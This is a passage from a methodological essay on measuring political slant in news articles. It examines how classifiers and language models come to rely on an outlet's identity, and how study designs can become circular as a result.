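It is unclear whether RatAA is worse at judging slant than the ordinary models, most of which scored around 80%. Chun and colleagues tested every model on a random split with labels that mostly follow the outlet, so a model that stops recognising outlets should lose accuracy there even if it gets better at judging articles. RatAA's accuracy on new outlets is unknown. Testing it on Baly and colleagues' source-disjoint split would be much more informative.

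### Why a classifier can't discard the outlet completely

Some loss of accuracy on copied labels is unavoidable. Let S be the outlet, Y the label and Z the encoder's vector, and suppose that each article's label is its outlet's rating, so that Y = f(S). If the encoder removes every trace of the outlet, Z is independent of S. Learning Z then doesn't change the probability of any outlet, and

P(Y = y | Z) = Σ P(S = s | Z) = Σ P(S = s) = P(Y = y),

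where the sums run over the outlets with rating y. The vector contains no information about the label. The best a classifier can do is always give the most common answer, so complete removal destroys the task.

A few conflict cases, where an article's label differs from its outlet's rating, barely change this. A prediction that is independent of the outlet can match the outlet's rating no more often than the most common rating occurs, and conflict cases can raise its accuracy by at most their share of the articles. In Chun and colleagues' data, 39.5% of articles have the most common label, so the limit is roughly 43% if about 3% are conflict cases. RatAA's 67.6% is far above that, so RatAA must have kept a lot of information about the outlets, as the 45% outlet accuracy also indicates.

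Research on domain adaptation, the use of a classifier on a different kind of data from its training data, has established a more general version of this limit. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves that making two domains' vectors more similar can increase the error when the domains have very different proportions of each label. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) gives a lower bound on the combined error across the two domains, and this bound rises as the vectors become more similar.

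Suppose every article in the Beacon, an invented newspaper, has the label "left", every article in the Sentinel, also invented, has the label "right", and the encoder makes the two newspapers' vectors indistinguishable. If a classifier using these vectors classifies 70% of Beacon articles as left, it must also classify 70% of Sentinel articles as left. It is then right for 70% of Beacon articles and 30% of Sentinel articles, an average of 50%. Any other percentage gives the same average.

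### Removing the outlet within each slant

A weaker aim is to make the vector independent of the outlet among articles with the same label. The vector can then indicate that an article leans left, but not which left-leaning outlet published it. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) describes training penalties for both complete independence and independence given the label.

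A classifier can't satisfy both unless it gives up on the task, as *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) shows for domains with different label proportions. Suppose there are only two labels, and 97% of the Beacon's articles but 3% of the Sentinel's are left. If the vectors depend only on the label, the two newspapers' chances of producing a vector z differ by

(0.97 − 0.03) × [P(z | left) − P(z | right)].

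Complete independence requires this difference to be zero for every z. Left and right articles would then produce the same vectors, so the vectors could not be used to predict slant.

The weaker aim allows perfect accuracy, but an encoder can fully meet it while still relying entirely on the outlet. Suppose an encoder identifies each article's outlet, looks up that outlet's rating and discards everything else. If the article labels are copied from outlet ratings, all left-labelled articles get the same vector, so the vector doesn't reveal which left-leaning outlet an article came from.

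Conflict cases, where an article's label differs from its outlet's usual slant, close the loophole. Suppose the Sentinel publishes a left-wing guest column and a careful reader labels it "left". The lookup encoder still gives it the Sentinel's usual "right" vector, which identifies the publisher among left-labelled articles and so breaks the condition. To meet the condition, the encoder has to represent the column by its content. Triplet training uses conflict cases for a similar purpose, separating articles from the same outlet that have different labels. This may be why it did better than adversarial adaptation.

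The AllSides collection has only 1,080 conflict cases, articles whose label differs from their outlet's. Each of the 73 outlets could have conflict cases with either of two labels, so there are about seven articles for each of the 146 combinations of outlet and label. Giving each conflict case 31 times the weight of an ordinary article would balance the two groups, but it would also magnify the effect of labelling mistakes and of a few columnists' styles. Collecting more conflict cases with blinded labels would be better.

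The right penalty also depends on how people labeled the articles. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) shows that the right technique depends on the causal structure of the data. If readers judge each article, the text causes the label, but if someone copies the outlet's rating, the outlet determines the label and also influences the text. A penalty that suits one kind of dataset may therefore be wrong for the other, even if the articles are identical.

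### Withholding the name from a language model

Leaving the source field, URL and masthead out of a model's prompt removes the direct effect of the outlet's name, because the prompt is then the same whichever outlet published the article.

The remaining risk is that the model infers the outlet from the text. Kennedy and colleagues' results suggest that this doesn't determine most answers. GPT-5 labelled 47.5% of AllSides articles correctly from their titles and bodies, whereas GPT-4o reached 88% on a smaller AllSides test set from outlet names alone. Suppose GPT-5 recognised the outlet of a share r of the articles, was right for 88% of those by using the outlet's reputation, and guessed at random on the rest. Then

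0.88r + 0.333(1 − r) = 0.475,

which gives r = 0.26. If GPT-5 had any skill at judging the other articles, the share would be lower still. The estimate combines two models and two samples, so it is only a rough guide. It also concerns how often GPT-5 used an outlet's reputation, and the model may have recognised more outlets than that.

Newer models are probably better at recognising outlets. In Desai and colleagues' tests on individual writers, Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, so outlets should be harder to recognise from a headline than from a full article. With more reasoning, its accuracy on Reddit accounts it rated a little familiar rose from 8% at the lowest effort setting to 38% at the highest. A list of possible reviewers raised its accuracy on 2,000 peer reviews from 55% to 76%. There are far fewer large newspapers than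 peer reviewers, so a model may recognise outlets almost as well without a list.

Nobody seems to have measured how often current models infer a newspaper article's publisher and use its reputation to label the article. A researcher could ask a model to label conflict cases without outlet names, then ask it in a separate conversation to name each article's publisher. If the model gives the outlet's usual label more often for articles whose publisher it can name, it may be relying on the outlet's reputation. These articles may also be more typical of their outlets, so the researcher would need to compare articles with similar content.

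### Prompts that tell the model to ignore the outlet

Sometimes the outlet's name can't be removed, for example when a model works from screenshots or an article discusses its own newspaper. Park and Kim looked for a prompt that would make models less sensitive to the name. They gave GPT-4.1 an initial prompt and that prompt's scores on ten articles, then asked it to write a better one. They repeated this, each time including all the earlier prompts and scores, until SIPS, their combined measure of name bias, fell below 0.3 or they had run ten rounds.

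The prompt for Qwen 2.5 grew from 550 to 2,969 characters over seven rounds before the process stopped. In the final version, the model must tag politically loaded words, score their strength from 1 to 3, and multiply the scores by weights for position and framing. For instance, a phrase in the headline counts twice as much as one in the main body. The model should answer "left" or "right" only if that side's share of the total is at least 20 percentage points above each alternative and each alternative has less than 25%. Otherwise it should answer "centre". It must return a single letter, so it can't write out this long calculation.

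Park and Kim then applied optimised prompts to the full set of articles. AS measures the size of the shifts that outlet names cause, and AC measures how well the direction of those shifts matches the outlets' leanings.

| Model | AS | AC | SIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.439 → 0.385 | 0.605 → 0.088 | 0.529 → 0.279 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.479 → 0.178 | 0.540 → 0.480 | 0.510 → 0.362 |
| Mistral Small | 0.426 → 0.133 | 0.525 → 0.441 | 0.478 → 0.356 |
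| Phi-4 | 0.468 → 0.228 | 0.482 → 0.330 | 0.475 → 0.366 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.358 → 0.209 | 0.414 → 0.399 | 0.387 → 0.363 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.266 → 0.094 | 0.532 → 0.364 | 0.421 → 0.293 |

As published, Qwen's results mean that outlet names still shifted its answers almost as much as before, but no longer toward the outlet's leaning. That would be a poor remedy, since an article's label would still depend on the outlet's name. Park and Kim nevertheless describe the remaining shifts as minor.

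Qwen's final AS and AC may have been swapped. SIPS treats the two alike, so it would be 0.279 either way. On the ten articles used to develop the prompt, Qwen finished with an AS of 0.100 and an AC of 0.400, close to the published figures in reverse order. The other five models also ended with a low AS and a higher AC. An AC of 0.088 would also be very strange. A single article can score only 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so at least 74% of the articles would have to score 0. On each of those, the average answer could not move left under left-leaning outlet names or right under right-leaning ones, yet would have to move noticeably under centre names.

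If the figures were swapped, the prompt reduced Qwen's AS from 0.439 to 0.088, a large improvement. Rerunning the final prompt would show whether they were. Some of the other results also need checking. For example, Phi-4's final AS and AC give a SIPS of 0.284 by Park and Kim's formula, not the reported 0.366.

With the prompt developed for Qwen, Gemma's AS fell from 0.479 to 0.178, so outlet names changed between 18% and 36% of its answers, down from at least 48%. The prompt helped a model it wasn't designed for, but many labels still depended on the name, whereas withholding the name would have reduced AS to zero.

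A lower AS doesn't show that the labels became more accurate. A model that answered "centre" every time would also have an AS of zero, and its SIPS of 0.24 would meet Park and Kim's target. Their method could easily have moved models towards that answer, because all ten development articles had the label "centre" and the final prompt makes "centre" the default. Park and Kim report no slant accuracy for the optimised prompts, so it isn't clear whether the models paid more attention to the articles or just defaulted to "centre" more often.

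## When the outlet is legitimate evidence and when it makes a study circular

Hiding an outlet's name makes a classifier depend more on the text, but it also removes information. Someone who wants the most probable label for a vague headline should usually keep the name, but someone studying how often a newspaper departs from its usual politics should remove it, because the name makes those departures harder to find.

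### An ambiguous headline

Suppose 80% of the items in an invented newspaper, the Courier, lean right and the other 20% lean left. One headline is "Governor signs border bill after long debate", which could just as easily come from either side. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the item leans right:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(text | right) / P(text | left).

The outlet gives prior odds of 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. The headline fits both sides equally well, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 80%. Without the outlet's name, the probability would be 50% if left and right items were equally common in the news overall. On headlines like this one, using the name legitimately raises expected accuracy from 50% to 80%.

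Now suppose the text does contain evidence, but the classifier identifies the correct side from it in only 75% of items. When it reads a Courier article's text as left-leaning, the likelihood ratio is 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3, and the odds that the article leans right are 4 × 1/3 = 1.33, a probability of 57%. The classifier therefore labels every Courier item "right", including all the left-leaning ones.

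| Classifier | Right-leaning items (800) | Left-leaning items (200) | All items (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 75% reliable | 600 correct | 150 correct | 750 correct |
| Text, 75% reliable, with outlet | 800 correct | 0 correct | 800 correct |
| Text, 90% reliable | 720 correct | 180 correct | 900 correct |
| Text, 90% reliable, with outlet | 720 correct | 180 correct | 900 correct |

If the goal is to get as many labels right as possible, ignoring weak evidence is the best policy, and the classifier in the second row labels 50 more items correctly by doing so. The correct labels it loses are all among the 200 items that differ from the Courier's usual slant, much as GPT-4o lost its correct answers on some conflict-case videos once it had the channel's name.

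If the reading is 90% reliable, a left-looking article has odds of 4 × 1/9 = 0.44 of being right-leaning, so the classifier labels it "left" and the outlet's name changes no labels. In this simple model, the name overrides the text whenever the reading is less reliable than the outlet is consistent. Real articles vary in how plainly they show their politics, so a good classifier would rely on the text in clear cases and on the outlet in vague ones.

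### Describing an outlet by its followers

Baly and colleagues worked mostly on preventing their classifier from relying on the outlet's identity, but they also tried giving it information about the outlet. For each outlet, they collected the profile descriptions of up to 1,000 Twitter followers, turned them into vectors and averaged the vectors. They did something similar with the outlet's Wikipedia page. They then joined the outlet's vector to the article's vector just before the classifier's final layer.

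On the source-disjoint split, the classifier had to learn which kinds of followers go with each label and apply this to new outlets. The table shows its accuracy with and without the BERT representation of the article.

| Text input | No outlet information | Wikipedia page | Follower descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.86% | 62.69% |
| Untreated BERT | 36.75% | 41.90% | 63.12% |
| BERT with triplet pre-training | 51.41% | 49.75% | 72.00% |

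Follower descriptions alone did better than any text-only classifier. Adding untreated BERT to them gained less than half a point. Baly and colleagues attribute this to untreated BERT having learned more about sources than about political language, which left it little to add to a description of the source. BERT with triplet pre-training, which discourages reliance on an outlet's style, gained 9.3 points. The LSTM with the same pre-training gained 7.3 points, reaching an accuracy of 70.03%.

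This is good evidence that text and outlet can complement each other, but the numbers are less reliable than they look. All of an outlet's articles share one follower vector, and a single test outlet accounts for 8.3 points, which is most of what the text contributed. Because the labels mostly follow outlet ratings, we also can't tell from the 72.00% whether the combined classifier would recognise a left-leaning column in a right-leaning newspaper.

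### When the outlet is the target

In outlet profiling, researchers want to know the slant of the outlet itself, and anything that identifies the outlet may be useful. *A Multi-View Media Profiling Suite* is a current example. Its benchmark uses a five-point scale, with 255 outlets rated left and 404 rated right. The researchers gathered five kinds of evidence:

- other sites with a similar audience, according to the web-traffic tool Alexa Rank;
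- links to other sites from the outlet's main page and up to 50 of its articles;
- five similar sites suggested by GPT-3.5;
- the text of the outlet's articles;
- its Wikipedia page.

They turned each of the first three into a network of sites and trained graph neural networks, which learn a vector for each site from its neighbours. They then tried several ways of combining these vectors with the text, including one that learns how much weight to give each kind of evidence for each outlet.

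A source-disjoint split matters even here, because a profiling system is most useful for sites that nobody has rated. The researchers therefore kept any outlet or news story from appearing in both the training and test sets. GPT-3.5's suggestions are harder to control, because the model may have grouped sites by political ratings it had already learned.

A profile also leaves out how much an outlet's articles vary. An outlet that publishes only centrist articles and one that publishes equal numbers of left- and right-leaning articles could both be labelled "centre". The suite's researchers present profiling as a practical alternative to checking articles one at a time, which takes a lot of work. Profiling makes sense for deciding which sites to monitor, but not for describing a particular article.

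### A study that assumes its answer

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often the Courier publishes articles from the other side of politics. The true share is still 20%. To make the example more realistic, suppose also that the politics of one article in ten are so clear that the classifier always labels it correctly, while the other nine get the 75% reading.

When the classifier is given the outlet's name, it labels the 20 plainly left-leaning items "left" and the other 980 "right". The Courier appears to have 2% cross-cutting items instead of 20%. If the true share doubles to 40% the next year, the measured share rises to only 4%. The researcher would report that the newspaper almost never runs cross-cutting items and that this hardly changed, and both findings would come from the classifier's tendency to label Courier items "right".

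Averaging the classifier's probabilities instead of counting its labels doesn't solve the problem. In the first year, the average is exactly 20%, but only because someone supplied 20% as the prior. In the second year, it is 25%, when the true figure is 40%.

A classifier that sees only the text also gets the share wrong. It correctly labels 155 of the 200 left-leaning items but also labels 180 of the 800 right-leaning ones "left", for a measured share of 33.5%. The next year it reports 44.5%, so it picks up 11 points of the 20-point change. If the researcher knows the classifier's error rates from hand-labelled articles, a standard correction recovers the true share:

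(measured share − false-positive rate) / (hit rate − false-positive rate) = (0.335 − 0.225) / (0.775 − 0.225) = 0.20.

The same correction works in theory for the classifier with the outlet's name, which has a 10% hit rate and no false positives, so the corrected share is 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.20. But 200 hand-labelled articles would include about 40 cross-cutting ones, and the classifier would detect about four. It could easily detect two or seven by chance, which would put the corrected share at 40% or 11%. The text-only correction would also be imprecise with so few articles. For a single newspaper, the researcher would do better to use the 200 hand labels alone, which give the share to within about 5.5 points. Classifiers become worthwhile when a study covers many outlets or many months.

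Comparisons between outlets err in the opposite direction, making the press look far more divided than it is. If a second newspaper mirrors the Courier, with 80% of its items leaning left, the true shares of right-leaning items are 80% at the Courier and 20% at the second paper, a gap of 60 points. The classifier with outlet names labels 98% and 2% of items as right-leaning, a gap of 96 points.

A recommender audit has the same problem if it studies which of a single channel's videos get recommended. When every video gets the channel's usual label, the results are identical whether the recommender picks the channel's fiercest political monologues or its weather reports. Channel ratings are enough for an audit of whether a platform recommends Fox News more often than CNN, because that audit compares channels.

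In *Fair and Balanced?* (2016), Budak, Goel and Rao avoided the assumption by having crowdworkers judge individual articles. Baly and colleagues object that the public has limited awareness of media bias, that the method doesn't scale, and that crawling articles at random doesn't guarantee coverage of each topic from different political sides. The last objection matters when building a training set, but a random sample is better suited to measuring how outlets differ, because they differ partly in which stories they choose.

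### The Media Bias Detector

The Media Bias Detector, led from the University of Pennsylvania, tries to judge single articles on a much larger scale. It labelled more than 140,000 articles that ten large publishers ran in 2024 (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, *The Media Bias Detector*, 2026). Software captures each publisher's homepage five times a day, and GPT-4o scores the 20 most prominent articles from −5 (strong support for the Democrats) to +5 (strong support for the Republicans).

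Haider and colleagues write that the system evaluates each article without knowledge of the publisher. The prompt on the project's *Methodology* page includes the article's text but no source field or URL. Before sending the text, the project removes advertisements, stock phrases such as "Enter your email address", and direct mentions of the publisher "outside the context of the story". Mentions within the story remain, as does the publisher's house style.

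This cleaning is more careful than most, and it requires separate work for each website, which is one reason the project started with only ten publishers. It now covers 21. But a language model is most likely to recognise large publishers, such as the New York Times and Fox News, from their text.

The project's main check on slant compares GPT-4o with three doctoral students in communication, who independently scored 50 articles. On average, the students' scores correlated at 0.756 with each other, and GPT-4o's correlated at 0.800 with theirs. In a preprint with the same title, Haider, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) had instead shown annotators GPT-4o's analysis and asked whether they agreed. The annotators fully or somewhat agreed 86% of the time. The independent scores are much better evidence, because people tend to accept a plausible answer they have already been shown.

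Haider and colleagues also ran the same prompt five times on each of 50 articles. The slant score was identical in all five runs for 35 of them, and the average correlation between runs was 0.99.

Neither consistency across runs nor correlation with the students' scores rules out reliance on the publisher. A table of publishers' reputations would give the same answer on every run. It might also correlate well with the students' scores if the strongly right-leaning articles came mostly from Breitbart and the strongly left-leaning ones from HuffPost. Haider and colleagues chose equal numbers of articles from five ranges of GPT-4o's scores, so the sample had plenty of strongly partisan articles. Calculating the correlation separately for each publisher would be a harder test, since a publisher's reputation is the same for all its articles, but fifty articles are too few for that.

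The project's comparison with earlier research has a similar weakness. The publishers' average scores closely match the estimates from Budak and colleagues' crowdworkers, with an R² of 0.976. R² is the share of the variation in one set of numbers that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. The close match supports the order of the publishers, but a model that recognised each publisher and scored it by reputation would probably match the estimates closely too. R² also ignores scale, so it would be just as high if GPT-4o had doubled every difference between publishers.

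Variation within publishers is better evidence. The New York Times leans left on the environment but is close to neutral on technology, and publishers' average scores change over time. The Wall Street Journal, which many people consider conservative, scores as the most neutral of the ten publishers. GPT-4o can't be producing these results from a fixed reputation alone.

The model could still be combining the publisher's reputation with the topic's. An earlier paper on the project, *Media Bias Detector* (2025), acknowledges that GPT-4o links climate change and women's healthcare with the Democrats, and immigration and crime with the Republicans, regardless of what an article argues. In an example from the preprint, GPT-4o described the tone of a Breitbart headline about a court letting Texas continue to bus migrants to New York as neutral and factual, but scored its slant +4 on the grounds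 that Republicans generally support the policy. Part of the difference between the New York Times's environment and technology coverage may therefore come from the subjects.

Recognising the publisher could also affect one of the project's main findings, that headlines lean more Republican than their articles. A full article gives a model more clues to its publisher than a headline does. If GPT-4o recognised left-leaning publishers from their articles and adjusted its scores to match, the articles would look more Democratic than their headlines. Haider and colleagues point out that tone shows no similar shift, which they take as evidence that the difference doesn't come from the length or style of headlines. But this doesn't rule out recognition, because recognising a publisher's politics is unlikely to change a score for tone. Comparing publishers would help test this, since the gap should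 reverse at Breitbart and Fox News if recognition causes it. Recognition is at best a partial explanation, because the gap is largest in business and economic news, where the articles are fairly neutral.

Haider and colleagues' main text reports no test of whether GPT-4o can infer the publisher from the cleaned articles, or whether doing so changes its scores. Its labels are still a much better basis for studying variation within an outlet than outlet ratings copied onto each article. Anyone using the labels this way should first have people score a few hundred of the outlet's articles, oversampling those that seem to depart from its usual slant.

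### Choosing the inputs

Researchers should decide what they want to measure before they decide whether to include the outlet.

| Target | Example | Inputs | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item's own slant | How often does a newspaper publish across party lines? | Text, with the outlet's name and obvious source cues removed | Blinded article-level labels, with conflict cases scored separately |
| The outlet's slant | Which unrated news sites lean right? | Name, audience, links and a sample of articles | Outlet ratings, on outlets absent from training |
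| The best guess about an item | Which label should a news app give a vague headline? | Text and outlet | Article-level labels, with accuracy reported overall and on conflict cases |

Researchers shouldn't study an outlet using best-guess labels that were partly based on the outlet's identity. This can easily happen by accident, because published datasets often have a single "slant" column and users may not check which inputs went into it. Dataset builders can prevent the mistake by storing the text-only label and the outlet's rating in separate columns. Users who want a best guess can then combine the two, but they couldn't reliably recover the text-only label from a combined one.
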